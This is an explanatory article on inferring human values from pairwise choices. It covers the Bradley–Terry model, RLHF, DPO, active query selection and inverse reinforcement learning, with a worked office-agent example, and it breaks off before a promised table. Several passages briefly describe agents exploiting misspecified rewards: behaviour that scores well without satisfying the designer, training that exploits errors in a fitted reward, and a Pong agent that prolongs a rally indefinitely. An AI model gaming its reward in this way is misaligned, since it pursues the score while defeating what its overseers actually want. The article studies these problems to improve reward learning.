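# Inferring human values for AI agents from pairwise choices over their behaviour

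## What is inferred, and from what

Preference-based reward learning is a family of statistical methods for working out what a person wants an AI agent to do, where an agent is a program that carries out a task through a sequence of actions. A person, called the evaluator, compares two things the agent did or might do and picks the better one. A fitting procedure uses many such choices to produce a reward function, a rule that gives each step of behaviour a number. Developers then train the agent to earn high numbers or use the rule to judge its work. The most familiar application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training at which developers push a language model towards responses that people prefer.

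The choices are this procedure's only source of information about people's values. Whether the reward function represents those values correctly depends on what the evaluator saw and on how the statistician assumed people turn opinions into choices.

### An agent and its behaviour

An agent that does office work for one owner is always in some state, which consists of the contents of the mailbox and calendar, the agent's permissions, and the task at hand. Each action it takes, such as moving a meeting or asking the owner for approval, leads to a new state, partly by chance. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. A segment is a stretch of a trajectory shown to an evaluator, and it can be very short. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017)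 showed people one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

Adding up the rewards over a trajectory gives the return, and adding them up over a segment gives the partial return. Many formulations also discount, so that later rewards count for less: they multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight. In symbols, a trajectory is s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, the policy is π(a | s), the reward is r(s, a), and the return is

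r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the Markov decision process as the standard formulation of reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. Researchers often drop the discounting for short clips. Christiano and colleagues did so, and noted that this treats the evaluator as indifferent to when things happen within a clip.

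Unlike a video game, office work has no score that can serve as the reward. An agent might handle a morning's tasks in three ways, each described by the minutes it saves the owner and the number of actions the agent takes without approval. Behaviour A saves 30 minutes with one unapproved action, B saves 10 with none, and C saves 40 with one. A simple reward function might give one point for every ten minutes saved and subtract an unknown number of points for each unapproved action.

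| Behaviour | Minutes saved | Unapproved actions | Score if an unapproved action costs 1 point | Score if it costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose an evaluator reliably picks B over A and C over B. For this person, twenty extra minutes do not justify an unapproved action but thirty do, so the penalty for the action is between two and three points. A choice between A and C would not help estimate the penalty, since both include one unapproved action. The inference assumes that the evaluator never makes a mistake and adds up minutes and approvals the way the reward function does.

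### Choice, preference and value

When the evaluator picks B over A, the pick is a choice, which a computer can log. The choice is evidence of a preference, the evaluator's judgement that B is the better behaviour. The value is whatever explains the preference. The evaluator may think people should keep control over what software does in their name, or may have been worried about the client whom the agent emailed without approval in A. Either value would produce the same preference between A and B. If the unapproved action were harmless, only the first would give the evaluator a reason to object.

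Writers on RLHF often conflate choices, preferences and values. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a 2026 course on RLHF, traces the warning against this to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a choice is not the same thing as a preference. People can choose against their preferences because they are rushed or tired, or on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which annotators who believed that their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they wanted it to have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues interpret such answers as survey measurements rather than direct observations of a stable underlying preference. On that reading, the wording of the question and the layout of the screen are part of the measuring instrument. Inferring values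 from preferences is less secure still, and some critics deny that preferences amount to values at all.

Utility theory is the basis for representing preferences as numbers. If a person's preferences obey a few axioms, such as preferring X to Z whenever they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then a utility function can assign each outcome a number so that the person always chooses the option with the highest expected number. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe the theory as very general, because anyone who knows the utilities can predict choices in untested situations. They also report that psychologists have documented people breaking the axioms since the 1970s. Lambert goes further, arguing that essentially none of the theory's conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift during labelling and shift with the framing of the question.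 A reward function is therefore an idealisation, and the practical question is how much these departures from the theory matter.

Ho and Griffiths distinguish between forward models, which predict a person's choices from their goals and beliefs, and inverse models, which infer the goals from the choices. Reward learning uses a forward model to make this inference, by looking for the reward function under which the recorded choices would have been likely. It therefore needs a forward model of how a person picks between two behaviours, and nearly everyone uses the same one.

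### The Bradley–Terry model

The formula bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A over B) = σ(β[score A − score B]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes one half, large positive numbers come out close to one, and large negative numbers come out close to zero. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably choices follow differences in score; many papers leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. In the office agent example, suppose the penalty for an unapproved action is one point, so that A scores 2 and B scores 1. The evaluator then picks A about 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, 95 per cent if β is 3, and half the time if β is 0. If the penalty is three points, B leads by one point, and with β at 1 the evaluator picks A only 27 per cent of the time. Someone who knew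 β and the value of a minute could calculate the penalty from how often the evaluator picks A.

The Bradley–Terry formula does not specify what the score is. Most authors use partial return. An alternative is regret, which measures how far a segment's decisions fall short of the best available ones in expected return. Any assumption that turns a reward function into the probability of each choice is called a preference model, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula with partial return as the score.

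The idea behind this inference dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He treated the impression each specimen makes as a quantity that fluctuates around a typical level, and inferred the distance between the two typical levels from the proportion of judgements going each way. In the simplest case, where all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount, a 76 per cent majority for one specimen puts the two about one unit apart, where a unit is the spread of a single impression. Thurstone called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct".

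In the same year, Thurstone applied the technique to moral opinion in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, measuring how serious people thought various offences were relative to one another. This was already an attempt to infer values from pairwise choices, though Thurstone admitted that the work required compromises "that the psychophysicist would not tolerate". Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone described the unit of measurement as "frankly subjective" but pointed out that the method still provides checks of internal consistency.

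Thurstone's fluctuations follow the normal curve. Replacing it with a logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model, and in practice the two models usually give very similar fits. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. In its original form, each item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Setting each item's strength to e raised to the power β × score gives the version above. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* named food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable fields of application.

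In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce argued for the formula from a principle called the choice axiom. Under this axiom, the relative odds of picking one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. If the evaluator favours A over B by two to one, adding C does not change that ratio. Hamilton and colleagues show that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when each option has a strength and people choose options in proportion to their strength. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, odds also multiply along a chain, so if the odds are three to one for C over A and two to one for A over B, they are six to one for C over B.

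Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that people violate two assumptions behind the formula: that only the difference in reward matters, and that preferences are transitive. An evaluator can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when a different attribute dominates each comparison.

Reward learning added a way to score things that nobody has compared. A chess rating belongs to one player, so a new player has to play before getting one. Christiano and colleagues instead fitted a neural network that computes a reward for any step of behaviour, so it can score every possible segment. Earlier researchers had also fitted rewards to preferences over trajectories, but in much simpler settings and often with hand-coded features. This is a large gain but also a large risk, because the agent is trained to find behaviour with high scores, much of which no evaluator has seen.

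### Why people compare

The owner of the office agent could in principle write the reward function down, but would have to state how many minutes an unapproved action is worth, for every kind of action. Few people know their own figures. Christiano and colleagues noted that even for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, it is unclear how to express the goal in terms of a robot's sensors. They warned that a simple reward function that only roughly captures the goal often leads to behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person who wrote it.

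When people can do a task themselves, they can demonstrate it instead of comparing attempts at it. They cannot easily demonstrate movement for a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape, but they can recognise a good backflip. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips and land upright using 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. Liu and colleagues argue that the same is true of language, where comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

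People can also be asked to score behaviour out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their absolute scores. It is less clear whether comparisons also teach a machine better. When a program gave feedback based on the true reward totals in place of a person, learning from comparisons still worked much better than learning from the totals on the robot tasks, probably because the size of rewards varied so widely there. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

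Comparisons also have drawbacks. A single pick shows that one behaviour is better (ordinal information) but not how much better (cardinal information). Some interfaces let evaluators rate the margin. Lambert mentions an eight-point scale that annotators used for Anthropic's early Claude models, but adds that almost everyone who trains on such data reduces it to "chosen" and "rejected". Evaluators also cannot judge what they cannot see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from the standard robot tasks because someone watching a video cannot see torque. Similarly, an owner who reads only a summary of minutes saved cannot judge an unapproved action that the summary leaves out.

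### Where the choices come from in 2026

Most of the data go into developing language models. In the standard sequence that Liu and colleagues describe, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on human demonstrations, fit a reward model to pairwise choices between its responses, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model. The choices come from paid annotators and from users; ChatGPT, for instance, has shown some users two answers side by side. Such choices are also sold for evaluating models. Arena, a company that grew out of a public website where visitors compare answers from two models, reached roughly $100 million in annual revenue in 2026, by Lambert's account within about eight months of launching its testing service for businesses.

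These comparisons mostly concern single responses. In terms of states and actions, the prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the episode ends there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note in a 2026 revision of their paper that preference models effectively don't differ in this setting, because the evaluator has no later decisions to take into account. To their knowledge, developers had not yet widely used comparisons of multi-turn interactions in training. Comparisons of single responses are therefore weak evidence of what people think of an agent that works unattended for a morning.

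Research has since moved towards comparing whole runs, though often no person makes the choice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) noted in *Aligning Agents via Planning* that existing benchmarks for reward models typically compare single responses. They built a benchmark of paired trajectories in which agents call software tools over 2 to 64 turns. Panels of three language models scored the trajectories. Two human annotators then checked 291 pairs, and their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.71 on complex planning to 0.86 on refusing unsafe requests (1 would be perfect). Both annotators followed the benchmark's written criteria, so the figures show that people can apply those criteria consistently, but they are weak evidence of what the annotators would have preferred without them.

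Other pairs come directly from task results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method, AgentQ, that runs an agent several times on one task, scores each run automatically, and takes the highest-scoring run as the chosen one and the lowest as the rejected one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry formula, including β, to complete trajectories, where the preferred run is the one with the more effective reasoning or the correct answer. The mathematics is the same as for human choices, but the fitted reward has a different meaning because labels that record success don't show whether the owner minds how the agent achieved it. If success were measured by minutes saved, C would always beat B.

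People still make the choices in some newer work on agents. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), evaluators choose between two clips of behaviour and mark their reasons from a fixed list, and the model learns to predict both the reward and the reasons. Computer Agent Arena, a public platform, collects people's choices between the runs of two agents operating a computer.

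## Fitting a reward to pairwise choices and choosing which pairs to show

Developers usually fit a reward function in a loop. They run the agent, cut its trajectories into segments, pair the segments and record which one in each pair the evaluator chooses. They then fit the reward function to these choices and use it to train the agent or to rank finished runs and keep the best. A retrained agent behaves in new ways, so they cut new segments from its runs and collect more choices.

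### From choices to weights

Suppose that nobody knows what a minute is worth to the owner of the office agent, or what an unapproved action costs. The reward function then has two unknown weights, w₁ for each minute saved and w₂ for each unapproved action:

score = w₁ × minutes saved + w₂ × unapproved actions

An evaluator compares behaviours like A, B and C many times, and the choices vary. A and B each win half of their comparisons, and C beats B 73 per cent of the time. With β set to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula converts each percentage into a difference in score. An even split means no difference, and 73 per cent means a difference of one point. Compared with B, A saves 20 more minutes and C saves 30 more, and each takes one more unapproved action. So

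20w₁ + w₂ = 0
30w₁ + w₂ = 1

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives w₁ = 0.1, and therefore w₂ = −2. One unapproved action lowers the reward by as much as saving 20 minutes raises it. The weights also predict that the evaluator will pick C over A 73 per cent of the time, because C saves ten more minutes. This comparison was not used in the fit, so if the evaluator picked C much more or less often than that, something in the model would be wrong. The first two percentages cannot reveal such a problem, because two weights can always match them exactly.

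Real data contain many more pairs than weights, and the equations contradict one another. The usual solution is to choose the weights that give the recorded choices the highest probability. Multiplying together the probabilities of all the choices gives the likelihood. Taking its logarithm and reversing the sign gives the cross-entropy loss, which the fitting procedure minimises:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen segment over rejected segment)

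With 100 comparisons of each pair, the weights above give an average loss of 0.64 per comparison. Reducing the penalty for an unapproved action from two points to one raises the loss to 0.74, which is worse than the 0.69 from treating every choice as a coin toss. The loss cannot reach zero here because the same evaluator gives different answers to the same question. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of known features, minimising this loss is logistic regression on the feature differences between the two options.

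Logistic regression also gives standard errors. With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of w₂ is about 0.75, which is large for a weight of −2, but the exchange rate of 20 minutes per unapproved action has a standard error of only about two minutes. The exchange rate is more precise because of the tied pair. An evaluator who is indifferent between A and B must regard the unapproved action as worth exactly the 20 minutes that separate them. The comparisons of C with B determine how many points a minute is worth, on a scale set by fixing β at 1.

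### A neural reward and a training loop

The same loss can train a neural network instead of two weights. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward network by minimising the cross-entropy above, with each clip's partial return as its score. Three processes ran at once. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted rewards, a second process picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to a person, and a third kept refitting the reward network to all the comparisons collected so far.

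The network could easily overfit a few hundred comparisons, so the researchers trained three versions of it, each on a different random resample, then put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. They also held back about a third of the data for each version to check how well it predicted unseen choices.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this was because the fitted network also rewarded behaviour that usually leads up to success, which makes learning easier. With 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven Atari games, agents learned a good deal on most games, but the one playing Q*bert never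 got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair, and each experiment with human feedback took between half an hour and five hours of their time.

Human choices sometimes worked better than choices generated from the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent they trained beat one trained directly on the game's score. On a task with a four-legged robot, the contractors had instructions to prefer clips of it standing upright, and their agent clearly outperformed one trained on choices generated from the true reward. This helped performance but makes the fitted reward harder to interpret, because the robot's reward partly reflected an instruction from the experimenters.

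The experiments also showed why developers have to keep collecting choices during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward network captured only part of the goal. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The early clips came from an unskilled player, so the network had no evidence about how to judge situations that a better player reached.

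### Training on choices without a separate reward

Training a language model on a fitted reward usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training. The penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in the fitted reward. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's.

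This objective has a known solution. For a prompt x and a response y, the best policy π is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ)

where π_ref is the reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same equation in reverse. If a trained model is the best policy for some reward function, that reward function must be

r(x, y) = τ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

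The leftover term is hard to compute because it requires summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. Developers can therefore write the probability of each choice in terms of the language model's probabilities and minimise the cross-entropy by adjusting the model directly.

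Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 10 per cent, and training raises the first, which the evaluator chose, to 20 per cent and lowers the second to 5 per cent. The first probability has doubled and the second has halved, so their ratios to the reference probabilities differ by a factor of four. The model now implies odds of four to one that the evaluator picks the first response if τ is 1, and two to one if τ is 0.5.

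DPO removes a stage of training but keeps the assumption that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also depends on the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi note that the implied reward is undefined for responses the reference model would never give, and unreliable for those it would give very rarely. The drift penalty holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the model on the way there. If one response is always chosen over the other, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two ratios grows. A variant called identity preference optimisation trains the model towards a fixed gap instead.

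Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that methods like DPO, when they learn from a fixed set of comparisons, need data covering everything the model might produce, while reinforcement learning that generates its own responses needs data covering only what the best policy would produce. Some developers avoid DPO's need for such broad data by repeatedly generating new responses, collecting choices on them and running DPO again, much as Christiano and colleagues kept collecting clips.

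DPO also makes it harder to find out what the evaluator values, because it produces no reward weights to read. The trained model still implies a reward for each response, but only relative to other responses to the same prompt. If the office agent were trained this way, it might ask for approval at the right times, but the figure of 20 minutes would not appear anywhere in the model.

### Keeping a distribution over reward functions

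All these methods return a single best fit. A Bayesian method instead keeps a probability for every candidate reward function and updates the probabilities after each answer, using Bayes' rule:

P(weights | answer) ∝ P(answer | weights) × P(weights)

Suppose the value of a minute is known to be 0.1 points, and the penalty for an unapproved action is equally likely to be one, two or three points. The evaluator picks B over A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that answer has a probability of 27 per cent if the penalty is one point, 50 per cent if it is two and 73 per cent if it is three. After the update, the three penalties have probabilities of 18, 33 and 49 per cent, so a high penalty has become more likely but none of the three has been ruled out.

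The doctoral thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes the small amount of information in each comparison as an important limitation of learning from pairwise choices. A demonstration shows what a person does at every step, whereas a comparison gives only a choice between two whole trajectories. Keeping a distribution over possible reward functions helps, because it shows what is still uncertain and therefore which pair would be worth showing next.

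### Choosing which pairs to show

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed a rule called volume removal. Each answer lowers the probability of the reward functions under which that answer was unlikely, and the rule picks the pair whose answer is expected to remove the most probability. Their method generated new trajectories that obeyed the physics of the system, so it did not need a stock of recorded behaviour. In a driving simulation, it approached the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not generate them.

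Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that this rule has a flaw. With two options, volume removal is greatest whenever both answers look equally likely. Two identical trajectories meet that condition perfectly, although the answer reveals nothing. The method had worked in practice only because its optimiser tended to get stuck on other, more useful pairs. Even then, many of the pairs were nearly identical. For example, if a robot could move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second and we wanted to learn how fast it should move, the rule would select 4.9 and 5.1 for a person to compare.

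Bıyık and colleagues recommended maximising information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is one bit for an even coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict from what is known so far. The second measures how hard it would still be if the weights were known, averaged over the candidates. A good pair has a high first term and a low second term, which means the learning system cannot predict the answer but the evaluator would have little doubt about it.

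The three candidate penalties for the office agent show the difference between the rules.

| Pair | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A against an identical copy of A | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A against B (20 minutes against one unapproved action) | 0.50 | 0.11 bits |
| Ten mornings like A against ten like B (200 minutes against ten unapproved actions) | 0.50 | 0.67 bits |

Volume removal cannot distinguish between these pairs. Information gain favours the last pair, because an evaluator with a penalty of one point would almost certainly pick the ten mornings like A, and one with a penalty of three points would almost certainly pick the others. The formula assumes that people can weigh ten mornings this reliably, which is doubtful. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged that their approach works only as well as its model of the person answering.

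They tested it with 15 participants on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by each rule. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from their answers to those questions. The researchers also proposed a stopping rule, which assigns each question a penalty for things like the evaluator's time and ends the questioning when no remaining question offers enough information to exceed its penalty.

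### Whether close calls are worth asking about

Other researchers argue for showing people the pairs that are hardest to separate. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a different goal, which is to correctly predict the winner of every pair in a fixed collection. For each pair, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference in score. A pair needs more answers if its interval includes zero, even if the interval is narrow. Once the interval excludes zero, the winner is clear, however wide the interval is. Standard statistical designs are based only on the width of the intervals, so they collect answers on pairs whose winner is already clear. On real preference datasets and synthetic data, Zhao and Jun's algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods.

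*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) follows similar reasoning and allocates comparisons in proportion to the variance of the answer. The variance is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and 0.09 for a pair that splits 90 to 10, so the even pair gets nearly three times as many comparisons.

These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the predicted choice for a pair can be close to 50/50 for two reasons. Either the learning system does not yet know what the evaluator values, or the evaluator is nearly indifferent. Selecting pairs by information gain favours the first kind and avoids the second. Yet near-indifference can be very informative, as the tie between A and B was about the exchange rate. Establishing that tie took about a hundred answers, though, and Zhao and Jun's guarantees exclude exact ties because an exact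 tie has no winner to find.

Pairs with nearly equal scores are useful only if people's choices respond to small differences. In the formula, even a tiny advantage shifts the odds slightly, so enough answers will reveal it. But a person who cannot see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second may pick the clip on the left, and asking again will not help. The pair that is most informative according to the formula may then produce the least reliable data. Choosing the better pair therefore requires knowing whether the evaluator can perceive the difference, and this cannot be determined from the scores alone.

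### Comparisons with random selection

Any selection rule should be tested against picking pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which their three reward networks disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than random selection. They called the rule a crude approximation. The obstacle to using information gain instead was computational, because it needs many samples from the distribution over reward functions. Those samples are easy to obtain for a handful of weights but take far more computation for a neural network with thousands.

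Zhou and Biyik (2026) get the samples with less computation in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. They first train the reward network briefly on eight comparisons and record how its weights move. From these movements they extract 200 directions, and afterwards the weights can vary only along them. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the weights' positions along these directions and updates it after each answer. The method then draws 100 reward networks from this distribution and uses them to calculate the information gain of candidate pairs.

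Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 further comparisons each. A program made the choices, roughly 5 to 15 per cent of which were wrong. The method predicted unseen choices at least as well as four alternatives, and took 12 minutes, while the most accurate alternative took 13 hours. Selecting pairs by information gain rather than at random raised the method's score only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Selection did clearly help a more conventional method that trains five separate networks.

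Zhou and Biyik's method did worse with other selection rules, and it did not beat random selection when it chose pairs by disagreement or by the entropy of the predicted answer. On preference labels from crowds of people, choosing pairs did not help any of the five methods. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the people in the crowd wanted different things, which a model of a single evaluator cannot represent. The policies trained on the various fitted rewards all performed about equally well, so better prediction of choices did not lead to better agents.

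Research on language models suggests the same. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new choices as training went on. They compared random pairs with a rule that chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of responses whose implied rewards were furthest apart. The rule did not consistently improve how often the trained model's responses won, and it made each cycle about 20 times slower. With random pairs, one weaker model lost much of its general ability on some runs, and the rule protected it from this. Oh and colleagues think a modern model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to teach it well.

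Their experiment is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It tested a single rule, which favoured wide gaps over close calls, and other AI models made the choices. Still, together with the crowd results, it is reason not to assume that active selection helps without evidence. The evidence for it is strongest when the reward has a few known features and one person answers all the questions, as in Bıyık and colleagues' robot studies. Those conditions hold for someone fitting two weights for one owner's office agent, but not for a company training a language model on the choices of thousands of people.

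### Segment length, starting point and answer options

Developers also have to decide how much behaviour to show in each pair. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful for training the reward network per clip, but less useful per frame. People needed a moment to understand even very short clips, while for longer clips their evaluation time grew in proportion to length. The researchers therefore used the shortest clips in that proportional range. Single frames were much less useful and would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

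An office agent's behaviour is harder to divide into segments. A rater can't judge a two-second clip of someone's calendar, and the harm from an unapproved email may not appear for hours. A segment covering a whole morning would include the consequences, but it gives only one choice for perhaps forty actions. To identify which actions mattered, the reward must be fitted to comparisons of many mornings that differ in different ways.

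Developers also choose where each segment starts. Two responses from a language model normally answer the same prompt, but Christiano and colleagues' clips generally began in different situations, because they did not assume that they could reset the environment to a chosen state. An evaluator may then prefer a clip because the agent started in a better position, and what the score should be depends on how people separate that position from the agent's decisions. Developers of software agents can easily avoid this problem by copying the mailbox and calendar and running the agent twice from the same copy. DPO needs a shared starting point anyway, because otherwise its normalizing term does not cancel.

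The last choice is which answers to allow. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. Bıyık also studied picking the best of several options, ranking them, and using a slider to show how strongly one is better. Ranking A, B and C gives the results of three comparisons at once. A slider can give even more information. If an evaluator never made mistakes, a slider position between the extremes would give an equation for the penalty for an unapproved action, while a pick gives only a limit on it. But real evaluators would have to use the slider consistently, which is difficult for the same reason that absolute scores are.

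## Inferring rewards from what people do, and combining that with their choices

The owner of the office agent could take over its controls for one morning instead of comparing mornings, and decide at each step whether it should act at once or ask for approval first. Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual way to learn from such a demonstration.

A planner takes a reward function and works out what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, taking what someone did and looking for reward functions that would have led a planner to do the same. Ho and Griffiths note that people routinely make this kind of inference about one another.

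### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the person behaves optimally and worked out which reward functions would make the observed behaviour optimal. Suppose the owner could have produced any of the mornings A, B and C, and produced C. If w₁ is the weight on each minute saved and w₂ is the weight on each unapproved action, then C scores at least as high as A only if 10w₁ ≥ 0, and at least as high as B only if 30w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. If the owner behaved optimally, then saving time doesn't lower a morning's score, and an unapproved action lowers it by at most as much as saving 30 minutes raises it.

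In a longer task the same test applies at every step. If the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrated action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. Songhwai Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contain a derivation of this condition, which in matrix form is

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a

Here R lists the reward of each state, P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrated policy, and Pₐ holds those under action a. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the return the person can expect from that state onwards.

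A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Many other reward functions pass too. Ng and Russell suggested picking the one that separates the demonstrated policy most clearly from its alternatives, which linear programming can find efficiently. This is a convention for choosing among the candidates and adds no evidence about how strongly the owner feels. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even perfect knowledge of someone's optimal behaviour does not determine their reward function.

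### Allowing for mistakes

A single mistake can also contradict a reward function that explains everything else a person does. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with the person's actions to get a probability for each candidate reward function. They assumed that a person is more likely to take an action if it, followed by optimal actions, gives a higher return, with probability proportional to e raised to that return.

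Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected to applying the formula one action at a time. They imagined three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first road. A driver who chooses action by action takes each first road half the time, so the separate route gets 50 per cent of the trips and the other two get 25 per cent each. On the way back the percentages are different. Ziebart and colleagues applied the formula to whole trajectories instead, which gives each route a third:

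P(trajectory) ∝ exp(return of the trajectory)

They derived this by looking for the distribution over trajectories that matches the average features of the demonstrations and assumes as little else as possible. To fit the weights, they adjusted them until the model's averages matched the demonstrated ones. With the weights from the earlier comparisons, 0.1 per minute and −2 per unapproved action, mornings A, B and C score 1, 1 and 2. The model then predicts an average of 31.5 minutes saved and 0.79 unapproved actions per morning. If the owner's mornings had those averages, the fit would return those weights. With an all-zero reward, the model predicts that the owner picks mornings at random, which would average 26.7 minutes and 0.67 unapproved actions, so that reward no longer perfectly explains whatever the owner does.

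Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They fitted one set of costs for all the drivers and then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the real one, compared with 77 per cent for the action-by-action model and 72 per cent for the fastest route. The improvement over the fastest route suggests the drivers cared about more than speed. However, accurate prediction does not show that the fitted costs were the drivers' reasons, since habit or ignorance of a better road would produce the same routes.

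### A written reward as evidence

The owner might also write down a reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating this as evidence of what the person wants, because people write reward functions with particular situations in mind. They assumed that a designer tends to write a reward function that produces good behaviour in the environment where the designer expects to use it:

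P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour it produces there)

Suppose the owner wrote the rule of 0.1 points per minute and −2 per unapproved action when the agent could only send emails and move meetings. The agent later gains access to the company's bank account. Read literally, the rule deducts two points for an unapproved payment, but a rule that deducted 200 for one would have produced the same behaviour when payments were impossible. The written rule is therefore no evidence about payments, and an agent that reasons this way would remain uncertain how bad an unapproved payment would be.

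Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot whose designer had written a reward for crossing dirt and grass but had not considered lava. The robot inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst of them, so it avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that followed the written reward literally. The method did less well when the designer defined the reward through a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

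The experiments used simulated designers and simple rewards. A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also miss good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions, and a pairwise comparison is one way to ask such a question.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all these kinds of evidence fit one formula. Whatever the person does, they have chosen one option from a set, and each option stands for some behaviour by the agent. The probability of choosing option c is

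P(c) = exp(β × score of c) / Σ exp(β × score of each option)

For two options this is the Bradley–Terry model. The table applies the scheme to the office agent.

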